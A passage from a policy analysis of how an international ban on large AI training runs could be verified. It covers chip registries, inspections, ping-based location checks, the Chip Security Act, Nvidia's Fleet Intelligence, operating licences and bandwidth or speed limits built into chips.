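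Totals can also balance even when the underlying records don't match. Suppose 5,000 of the 930,000 registered chips had entered the country illegally and were never part of the million shipped there. Only 925,000 of the shipped chips would then be on the register, leaving 65,000 to find. Matching serial numbers would reveal the discrepancy. Investigators could then compare the 5,000 unexpected chips with those missing elsewhere, but only if governments pooled their records.

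Inspectors limited to samples could pick about 290 serial numbers at random from the million sales and ask to see each chip. This would give them a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 8,000. They would also pick around 15 chips with innocent explanations and have to investigate those. The method would fail if the government had deleted the suspicious sales before handing over the records.

### A two-year timetable and a 120-day deadline

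An appendix to the November draft sets out a timetable for finding clusters, starting with the largest. It also rates how useful different methods would be to a government searching its own country and to other countries checking that search. The table gives the ratings for supply-chain tracking, which consists mainly of sales records.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Registered by | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Use in a domestic search | Use in international checks |
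|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 2.8 hours | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Somewhat useful | Very useful |

Sales records matter more for finding small clusters when the inspectors are foreign, probably because they have fewer other ways to find them. Satellites can spot a site with 10,000 chips by its size, heat and electrical equipment. But a hundred H100s draw only 70 kilowatts, or around 140 with cooling and other equipment, which is not unusual for a commercial building. A government can send police to search such a building, but a foreign inspector first needs a reason to suspect it.

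Chip companies would have to prepare well before the agreement took effect. By day 10, investigators would be relying heavily on server vendors and their sales networks to find clusters of more than 1,000 chips. By day 100, they would be using supply-chain records to look for chips at AI start-ups and research organisations.

Most deadlines in the table are close to the time the smallest cluster in each group would need for a prohibited run, but the largest cluster could finish one sooner. Under the timetable, governments are not expected to find a cluster of 99 H100s until year 2, but it could finish a prohibited run in 118 days and complete six by the end of that year. It would reach the post-training limit, 10²³ FLOP, in under 12 days.

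The appendix's timetable also conflicts with Article V of the agreement, which gives each Party 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate *all* its covered clusters. The appendix allows two years for clusters with between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A government that discovered a hidden cluster of 40 chips in month 15 would be on schedule under the appendix but almost a year late under Article V.

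Treating the 120 days as a deadline for owners to report, and the two years as time to search for those who did not, partly reconciles the two periods. The appendix supports this reading, since under it owners are expected to have reported every covered cluster by day 100. But Article V makes the government responsible for finding the clusters as well as collecting the reports. A revised text could require reports within 120 days and "reasonable efforts" to find unreported clusters, the standard both drafts already use for monitoring chip sales.

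A slower, staged schedule might give states more opportunities to hide chips, according to the drafters' notes on the If Anyone Builds It website. As one example, the notes suggest giving states 10 days to declare clusters of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. In those 40 days, a 10,000-chip cluster could complete more than 30 prohibited runs.

Moving the chips could take longer than finding them. Under the appendix, owners would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents to secured sites, some of which might need extra space. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice of each move, so they would need to give it by day 106 to meet the 120-day deadline. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could speed this up by buying chips or offering cheap electricity to owners who bring theirs in.

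### Broken and retired chips

An owner could try to remove a working chip from the register by declaring it broken. To prevent this, broken chips would count as working until the monitoring body certified their destruction. The same rule would apply to surplus and retired chips, and owners could not destroy any chip without oversight.

Certifying the destruction of dead chips would take a lot of work. Assuming 2% of chips failed each year, a stock of 40 million H100s would produce 800,000 dead chips a year, or about 2,200 a day. Each would eventually need a destruction certificate unless someone repaired it. Retired chips would add to the total. Epoch AI notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, so many of the chips sold in the recent boom will still be in use when a ban begins and will wear out while it is in force.

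#### Warranty returns

When a chip fails under warranty, its maker may send a replacement and then repair, strip or scrap the old one. Under the drafts, the old chip would stay on the register after its replacement arrived. A data centre with 100,000 chips and a 2% annual failure rate would have 2,000 failures a year. If destruction took six months to arrange, about 1,000 failed chips would be on the register at any time.

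Inspectors could not ignore a thousand chips reported dead, because if the chips actually worked, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than 12 days. Someone would need to lock the chips up and test a sample, probably with the maker's equipment.

Repair centres, like warehouses, would have to become declared facilities if they held more than 16 H100-equivalents, even if the chips were broken. Nvidia and the server makers might respond by closing smaller centres or by sending technicians to repair chips at the customer's site.

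Makers would need permission even to cut open a faulty chip to find out why it failed. This destroys the chip, so an inspector would have to oversee the work. A standing arrangement for each laboratory, with a log of serial numbers, would be more practical than a separate request for every chip.

#### Refurbished chips and spare parts

Reselling a used chip that still worked would follow the same rules as selling a new one. Refurbishing broken chips would be harder, because the drafts forbid salvaging components without permission. A repair shop would need permission, for example, to fix two faulty H100 boards with parts from a third.

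The drafts do not define "component". An H100 comes mounted on a circuit board with ordinary power-supply parts, and a strict reading would stop a shop from reusing even those. An annex could let licensed shops reuse such parts without approval but require approval to remove a logic die or HBM. Scher and colleagues want governments to watch the repair trade for black-market activity, and licensing would give governments a list of shops to visit.

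The last difficulty is proving which chip someone has destroyed. A dishonest owner could put the label from a working chip on one too damaged to identify electronically. The inspector would then certify that the working chip had been destroyed, and the register would no longer list it. Makers could reduce this risk by permanently marking each new chip in several places, but for the millions already sold, inspectors would have to rely on whatever marks the makers had used.

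## Making chips report where they are

Both MIRI drafts let states wait up to 90 days between updates to a register of AI chips. Location verification, a technical or physical check that a chip is where its owner says it is, could reveal much sooner that a chip had moved. In the leading technical method, a distant computer sends the chip a message and times the answer. Congress is considering a bill that could make such checks compulsory for exported chips, and Nvidia has announced that some foreign customers must use its tracking software. MIRI's drafters treat firmware tracking as a supplement to inspections, because owners can decline to install an update and governments could probably defeat the checks.

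### How a timed message limits where a chip can be

Ping-based location verification takes its name from the ping, a short network message that asks for an immediate reply. It works because no signal travels faster than light. A check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends back the result.
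3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key, which confirms that this particular chip signed this particular number.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance the message could have covered in that time.

The number has to be random, or someone could record an old answer and replay it from another machine. The message travels out and back, so the time covers the distance twice:

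distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, and a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km, according to *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the verifier sends a message, the round trip at the speed of light puts the chip at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. If the signal travelled only through fibre, the limit is about 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, because radio links can carry signals through the air at nearly the speed of light.

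Suppose the server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, and light would need more than 13 milliseconds to get there and back, so a chip that responds in 10 milliseconds is not on Hainan. It could still be in Malaysia, Thailand or much of Indonesia. Using several servers can narrow this down, since the chip must be within a certain distance of each one, in the area where the circles around them overlap.

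A busy router, a winding cable or slow processing on the chip can make the chip seem farther away than it is, never nearer, so the server can ping many times and keep the fastest answer. But if the chip takes a millisecond to sign each number, the radius of its circle grows by 150 km unless the verifier can safely subtract that time.

An export regulator mainly wants to know whether a chip has crossed a border. Suppose the nearest forbidden territory is 600 km from the server. Light takes 4 milliseconds to travel there and back, so any chip that responds faster must be on the permitted side. Signals travel more slowly through fibre, so a compliant chip connected by fibre has to be within 400 km of the server to respond in time, and closer still if the cable takes a detour. A worldwide system would therefore need many servers.

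Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that verifying chip locations would take 100 to 500 servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over 40 million H100-equivalents, that is at most about 31 cents each a year. Most of the expense would probably come from writing secure firmware, keeping the registry and investigating alarms.

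In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compared timed messages with GPS and found the messages much less precise but harder to fake. Roofs and metal racks also weaken GPS signals. IAPS recommended combining the timed messages with a central chip registry, since a chip's location is of little use unless the regulator knows where the chip is supposed to be.

### What the chip, firmware and servers must provide

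The chip needs a secret key that its owner cannot read or copy. Nvidia's chips already contain suitable keys, according to Transformer, which also describes a demonstration on an H100. The verifier needs the matching public key, and the best place to record it would be the factory, alongside the serial number. Inspectors counting chips there could then confirm that each finished chip had exactly one entry.

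The chip's firmware, or low-level software, has to sign challenges quickly and predictably, and prevent the owner from replacing it with an altered version. Makers could add this function to some existing chips through an update and build it into new ones. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei would each have to do this for their own designs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the variety of chips and networks among the unsolved problems for such systems.

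The servers need accurate clocks, known positions and protection against tampering. Somebody must also maintain the list of where each chip should be and update it whenever a chip legitimately moves. A data centre that keeps its AI machines off the internet for security would need a server inside its own network.

The secret key is the weakest part of this arrangement. If someone copied it out of a chip, another machine near the server could answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access to the chip may be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and report up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

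Fingerprinting would have to be far more reliable than a small test can show. If it misidentified one chip in a thousand, a single check of 40 million chips would produce 40,000 errors. A chip's fingerprint might also change with age or temperature.

### What CSET found

The most detailed assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. It examines location verification as a way to enforce American export controls.

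CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, an outsider must be able to confirm the result, the result must be precise enough to use, cheating must be difficult, and the check must work repeatedly. Feldgoise described the outcome to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published in October.

| Method | How it would locate a chip | Met all four criteria |
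|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends the chip to be examined | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chip on camera | No |
| Inventory software | A program lists the owner's hardware | No |
| GPS | Satellite signals give a position | No |
| Network topology | The networks the chip connects to suggest a region | No |
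| Pings | Trusted servers time the chip's answers | Yes |

All five rejected methods fell short on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

#### Cost

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what pings and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

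CSET expects the advantage of pings over inspections to grow as companies install more chips. This is probably because every inspection needs people and travel, while one more ping costs almost nothing once the system exists. CSET describes the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial".

Feldgoise told Tavenner that stopping all smuggling would be impossible, and that the aim is to find and disrupt large smuggling rings. Cost per diverted chip is a sensible measure for that aim, but it is less suited to a ban because a single hidden cluster could defeat the ban.

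#### Weaknesses

CSET warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Pings are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites CSET's work. That distance corresponds to a timing error of only a third of a millisecond in fibre. A circle with a 32 km radius is larger than Luxembourg, and pings cannot reliably tell apart two data centres inside it. Some data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor are less than 32 km from others in Singapore.

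A correct location also does not identify the person using the chip, who may be renting it from another country.

Avellar points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that pings reveal little about a chip before someone installs it. A boxed chip in a warehouse cannot respond to them. This gap is serious because smugglers can divert chips on the way to the customer. The regulator can start asking questions once a chip misses its expected installation date, but by then the chip may be in another country.

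Even so, CSET expects location checks to help by giving investigators leads when chips are in the wrong place and by forcing smugglers to spend money on evading the checks. Feldgoise thinks no one can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

#### Who should run the system

CSET recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up on its leads. At first, regulators would let each company choose its method. After a test period, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, could require the methods that worked best.

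One body would keep track of every chip's intended location, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Without such a body, a distributor that sold a chip and a buyer that resold it could each assume the other would report a problem.

CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest such as a chip designer checking on its own customers. Under the November draft, the United States and China would also both have to trust the operator, and certification by BIS alone would not satisfy Beijing.

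### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would have required exporters to equip high-performance AI chips with "chip security mechanisms" before shipping them and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips ended up after export (*Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

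In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a more flexible version of the Chip Security Act with longer deadlines. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a critic who claims no legal experience, quotes the new text and compares its deadlines with the earlier ones.

| Duty | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on covered chips sent abroad | Within 180 days | Within one year |
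| Issue a rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Require stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if judged appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026, the first requirement could take effect as late as December 2027, and stronger mechanisms as late as December 2030. MIRI's drafts would give states 120 days to register and gather their chips, which is too little time to wait for the bill's requirements to take effect.

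The March version does not require pings. A mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify. The Commerce Department would decide which kind to require. Rehman objects to "periodic" because owners could prepare for a visit they expected, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice.

#### The dispute over feasibility

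The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the proposals in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review.

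Foster's account is weak evidence on its own, because Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm it. His account and the association's objection could also both be true. Nvidia might be able to add pings to its own recent chips while smaller companies struggled, and a method that works on one H100 could fail across millions of chips. Estimates of the time needed range from six months to two or three years, according to Transformer.

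Other critics doubt that the data would be useful. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, and that knowing a GPU is in Singapore does not reveal whether it serves an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The second point is correct, and CSET accepts it. But the bill is mainly meant to detect chips that have been moved to a forbidden location, and a rough location is often enough for that.

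Location reporting has also raised fears of surveillance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replies that companies would hold the data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That might reassure customers, but a ban could not rely on it, because foreign inspectors would have to take each company's word that it had nothing to report.

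#### Status in December 2026

Like the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act could pass as part of the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill by mid-October, as Cooper and Burke note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Senator Tim Scott had not signalled support for the chip measures before December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

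As of December 6, 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has meanwhile introduced its own tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 and made generally available for free in May 2026. Nvidia presented it mainly as a tool for managing large numbers of GPUs, with warnings about overheating, faults and idle machines.

The system runs a small program, or agent, on the server that contains the GPUs. The agent sends readings such as temperature, power use and memory errors to a service in Nvidia's cloud. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia published the agent's source code so customers could check what it collects.

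Fleet Intelligence can also perform attestation, in which a GPU produces a signed record of its firmware and Nvidia checks the record against the approved version. This gives good evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running unaltered firmware, but does not show where the GPU is. To locate the GPU, the system uses server data and the time messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

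Nvidia supports attestation on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 and can use only the monitoring. Nvidia has sold millions of Hopper chips, so a large part of the existing stock would lack attestation unless Nvidia extended it to them.

#### The rule for foreign cloud companies

Early in November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud providers there would have to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, three days before its chief executive testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced a broader rule. It will require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. Nvidia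 also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

In its announcement, Nvidia did not give a start date, specify which generations of GPU the rule covers, or explain what would happen to a company that refused. It also did not commit to sharing data with BIS outside of audits.

Some customers may accept the rule because they need export licences. The Commerce Department's new restrictions on remote access, issued in November, require a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, said the company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. He also worried that the restrictions could slow sales to honest buyers.

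Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if each had the capacity of three H100s, that would be less than 1% of a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents. The new rule will add more, but it leaves out the large American cloud companies, which own most of the world's AI chips. It also relies on software that runs on the customer's computer. That may suit a company that wants to stay on good terms with its supplier, but it protects much less against an owner who intends to cheat.

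### What location checks would add to a ban

The main benefit would be faster detection. If a government removed 1,000 H100s from a declared facility just after updating its register, it could use them to complete a prohibited training run in less than 12 days, and seven such runs before the next update was due. With daily pings, the monitoring body would notice within a day that the chips had stopped responding, and could send inspectors during the first run.

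It would also have to distinguish those chips from ones that were silent for innocent reasons. Suppose one chip in a thousand fails to answer on an ordinary day because of a fault, repair or network problem. A site with 100,000 chips would have about 100 silent ones, so the loss of another 1,000 would be obvious, but the loss of another 16 probably would not. The monitoring body could ask for an explanation of any chip that stayed silent for several days, then have an inspector check a random sample.

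Pings would be less useful for confirming that a chip was in its declared facility, because an owner could move it to a secret site across town without leaving a 32 km circle.

In principle, a server inside each facility could locate chips more precisely, because an answer within a hundredth of a millisecond would put a chip no more than 1.5 km away. Existing chips may take longer than that to sign the challenge, so makers might have to add timing circuits to new ones. Until then, cameras and seals on the server racks would probably be a cheaper way to show that chips had stayed in the building.

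#### Trust between governments

American servers in Seoul or Tokyo could confirm that a chip was somewhere in north-east Asia, but not which Chinese data centre it was in. The United States and China would each need servers inside the other country to get that precision. Each government would control the buildings and cables around the other's equipment, so both would want seals and regular inspections.

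The keys would also have to be trustworthy. Nvidia controls the certificates used to verify its chips' identities, and Huawei would presumably control its own. A government could secretly order either company to create false identities for chips it wanted to hide. Inspectors could make this harder by recording the keys at the factory and later checking them against randomly chosen chips.

A government also has more time, money and technical skill than most smugglers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as a problem that still needs research. So a ping alone would be poor evidence that a government was complying, though a missing or suspicious response would still be a good reason to visit.

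#### Old chips and new ones

The concern that owners might decline the update applies mainly to chips outside declared facilities. Inside them, a national law could make the update a condition of operating, and inspectors would notice an owner who refused. But the owner of a hidden cluster could leave its firmware unchanged and keep it offline. Pings would not find chips that had disappeared before the ban began.

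New chips would be easier to equip, because makers could install the location-reporting function before sale and record each chip's key as it left the factory. If a chip then missed a check-in, inspectors would know its serial number, expected site and last known holder. They would still need other hardware mechanisms to learn what a chip was computing.

The Chip Security Act could give this work a head start. Rehman points out that section 6(c) would let the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every advanced chip exported, and argues that Congress should make the record compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. However, the bill covers only exported chips, so the record would omit the large share that stays in the United States.

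## Building limits on use into chips

Inspectors who knew where a chip was would still need to find out whether its owner was running an existing AI, which both MIRI drafts allow, or training a forbidden one. Article VII lists several ways to do this, some of which would require Nvidia, Google and other chip designers to add features that so far exist mainly as designs, simulations and early prototypes.

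### What Article VII allows

Parties would accept "continuous on-site verification" of chip use at every declared facility, and the monitoring body would choose the methods. Both drafts suggest resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators could also declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to check. On-chip mechanisms, meaning hardware or firmware that reports on or limits a chip's use, are another option, so a ban could begin without them.

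Neither draft gives chip designers a deadline for installing anything. The monitoring body would lead the research, and Parties would "support these efforts" in ways to be specified in an annex. But if the available methods could not rule out forbidden training, owners would have to switch their chips off. Designers would therefore have a commercial reason to help, since few customers would buy chips they might not be allowed to run.

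The monitoring body could also restrict the links between chips, their speed and the numerical precision of their calculations. The November draft by Scher and colleagues would also let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. The September draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website has no such provision.

The Chip Security Act comes closest to setting a deadline for building limits on use into chips because, according to CSIS, its stronger security mechanisms could include anti-tamper features and ways to throttle a chip.

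### Signed usage reports

The simplest on-chip mechanism would count the operations a chip performs and sign the total with the chip's secret key, so that its owner could not alter the report without being detected. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. But Nvidia designed these counters to find faults, and firmware can access them. The paper describes them as the cheapest basis for usage reports and the weakest against someone determined to cheat.

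The total number of operations would not reveal much by itself. Under MIRI's assumptions about efficiency, 1,000 H100s can perform about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. At that pace, a site that only ran old models would legally do nearly eight times the computation of a forbidden training run every quarter.

Inspectors would also need to know whether the model was changing. Training alters a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while running the model leaves them unchanged. Shavit proposes that a chip's firmware save the weights from time to time and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does. A chip that reported the same fingerprint all month was probably running one fixed model. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the chip's computations to confirm that the fingerprint belonged to the model in use.

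Some of this might not require new chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device would fingerprint all the data going in and out, and inspectors could later rerun some requests on a separate cluster to check whether the outputs matched. The design is meant to fit existing sites with 100,000 accelerators or more. The proposal does not cover the search for hidden communication devices, so somebody would still have to inspect the building.

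### Operating licences

An operating licence is a signed code that lets a chip work for a limited time or a limited number of operations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that an expiring licence is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because an owner could block a signal to stop. Blocking messages to a licensed chip would only keep it from receiving a new licence, so it would stop working when the old one ran out.

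The most detailed design is by Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It works in four steps:

1. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs the number and returns it as a licence that nobody can reuse.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the power comes on.
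4. Each operation reduces the allowance, and the chip stops working when none is left.

Petrie would build thousands of independent copies of this circuit into every chip, so that defeating one would not unlock the rest. Each copy needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 copies would add only about 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the chip can check a licence offline, so it would not need an internet connection.

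Deciding how long a licence should last would be harder. Petrie suggests a period of days, so that chips can keep working through a network failure. With 1,000 H100s, a forbidden run would take 11.7 days, and daily licences would give the authority several chances to interrupt it. But 100,000 H100s could finish the same run in 2.8 hours. Licences at the largest sites would have to expire sooner than that, so even a short fault in the licensing system could shut down legitimate services.

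*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes giving each chip a budget of operations instead. Like a usage total, a budget would not show whether a chip was training a model or running an old one. A licence can stop a chip once someone suspects a violation, but it does not help detect violations.

A ban would need chips to stop completely when their licence expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal in which unlicensed chips would fall back to 1% of their normal performance. That might be enough for export controls, but 100,000 H100s at 1% have the computing power of 1,000 at full speed and could still complete a forbidden run in under 12 days.

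Licences would be especially useful for chips that go missing. If smugglers diverted a shipment, the authority could refuse to renew its licences, and the chips would stop working wherever they were. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, add that this could help rebuild trust between governments, because a state that had genuinely lost some chips could show its rivals that nobody could use them.

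### Limits on the links between chips

A cap on bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data, could let an owner run models while making it hard to train them. Large training runs divide the work among many chips. Each group of chips calculates how the model's weights should change, and the groups combine their results before continuing. When the same chips run a finished model, each group can answer different users and sends little except text.

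Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s in groups, or pods, of about 64. Chips within a pod have fast links, but each pod can exchange only 1 gigabyte per second with the others. The company wants to train a model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one full set of changes is 140 gigabytes. Sending its own changes and receiving the combined result takes each pod

2 × 140 ÷ 1 = 280 seconds.

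If training requires 100,000 such exchanges, they take 324 days. A forbidden run that would otherwise take 12 days then takes about 11 months, roughly 29 times as long. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends aiming to slow such runs by a factor of more than 100.

Inspectors could impose such a cap without help from chip designers. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting the chips with slower cables, which cameras and seals could protect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such external limits as achievable in the near term but calls limits built into the chips speculative. A built-in limit would be harder for an owner to remove, but it would take years to reach most chips.

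#### Training that communicates less

Newer methods let each pod train by itself for many steps before combining results. If the pods in the example exchanged data only once every 100 steps, the exchanges would take a little over three days instead of 324. The whole run would take about 15 days, so the cap would achieve very little. According to the same survey, start-ups have already used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections.

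Tightening the cap to 10 megabytes per second could restore the delay, since those less frequent exchanges would again take 324 days. A pod could still serve text, because even 100,000 words a second would use less than one megabyte per second. The cap would hamper video services and any model too large for one pod. The survey found no published analysis of which limit would stop frontier training without disrupting legitimate work.

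The size of the pods also matters, because a cap on links between pods doesn't limit training within a pod. A pod of 64 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about six months.

#### Training that mostly generates text

Reinforcement learning is a harder case. Developers now use it widely in post-training, especially to teach models to reason. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Writing the answers can take most of the computation, and the chips involved do the same work as they do when serving customers.

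If four-fifths of the computation goes into writing answers, four pods of 64 H100s could write them while a fifth pod adjusts the weights. Under MIRI's efficiency assumptions, which are generous for text generation, the five pods would reach the drafts' post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in under four days. The fifth pod would have to send the others new weights periodically. At 1 gigabyte per second, it could supply all four in a little over nine minutes, so hourly updates would fit easily under the cap.

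At 10 megabytes per second, the same transfer would take more than 15 hours and slow training considerably. But developers can choose to adjust only a small part of a model, which leaves much less to send. Scher and colleagues rely on a difference in bandwidth that they describe as true of "the algorithms of 2025". That difference is therefore much less useful for reinforcement learning than for older kinds of training.

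Signed fingerprints of the weights would work better here. An honest service might change its model every few weeks, while the four writing pods would load new weights every hour. Inspectors who saw that pattern could ask to examine the fifth pod. A bandwidth cap would still help by slowing frequent changes, but it would need to be combined with the reports.

### Limits on speed and precision

A cap on arithmetic speed could also slow down training more than it slows down running a model. To write each word, a chip fetches the model's weights from memory but does relatively little arithmetic with them. Training does far more arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches. A chip with fast memory and slow arithmetic could therefore still generate text reasonably well, although it would be slow to read long documents.

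In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) and colleagues at Princeton tested a related idea by simulating an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, and restricting parts of its memory system while it ran language models. Shrinking a shared cache (a small, fast memory on the chip) to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of prompts by up to 80% but hardly affected the writing of answers. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly cut the speed of writing by 80% and left reading almost unchanged.

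The four most promising controls needed fewer than about 10,000 additional one-bit storage circuits, a negligible number for a GPU, and took effect within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second. Training processes large batches of data, much as reading a prompt does, so a smaller cache might slow it too, but Ma and Forzani did not simulate training. They wanted to restrain a dangerous AI that was already running and assumed that nobody could alter the hardware. Anyone designing a ban would have to consider governments that might try to alter it.

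An 80% cut would also be too small for the largest sites. It would make a job take five times as long, so 100,000 H100s would need 14 hours for a forbidden run instead of 2.8.

In the drafts, limits on precision have the narrower purpose of separating AI from other computing. AI calculations usually use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while many scientific simulations need 64. An H100 restricted to 64-bit arithmetic would be useful for weather forecasting but would run at only about a thirtieth of its peak AI speed. This might suit a national laboratory that didn't want foreign inspectors to see its work. It wouldn't help at a commercial AI site, where training and running models both use low precision.

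### How long it would take

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a CNAS report by Onni Aarne and colleagues, found that leading chips already had many of the necessary features, but that their makers had not designed them to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Its summary gives the most influential estimate of how long leading firms would need to make the hardware secure enough, which is between 18 months and four years.

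Both drafts cite the report's more specific estimate for a government that would cheat only if it expected to avoid detection. A strong design would take two to five years, while weaker ones might be ready in months. MIRI's drafters knew of no significant progress by late 2025, so they counted the two to five years from then. The report estimates four to eight years for chips that could withstand an open attack by a state, according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a Forecasting AI Futures blog post from about early 2026.

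| Mechanism | Development | Reaching most chips |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware that uses existing security features | Months | By software update, where owners install it |
| Secure add-on for existing chips | 1–2 years | About 1 year to make and fit |
| Strong protection against secret cheating by states | 2–5 years | 1–2 years by retrofit, or about 4 years through new chips |
| Protection against open attack by states | 4–8 years | 3–5 years to replace the chips at major data centres |

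Retrofits are faster because a simple security processor can be sealed in a case with an existing AI chip. Making the processor doesn't require the most advanced factories, but workers would have to handle every chip. The drafters' figure of one to two years assumes that governments already track the chips. Counting from late 2025, strong protection could reach existing chips between late 2028 and late 2032. Inspectors would have to work without this protection when a ban began, because declared facilities would have to be ready within 120 days.

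#### What exists so far

Progress since 2024 has been modest. In November 2024, developers demonstrated an early prototype of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor that checks the data entering and leaving an AI chip. Funders gave FlexHEG projects about $4 million that month. According to the blog Forecasting AI Futures, none of the projects was active by early 2026 because of high costs and a lack of customers. The blog also mentions two start-ups, Tamper Sec and Earendil, that are developing physical protection against tampering.

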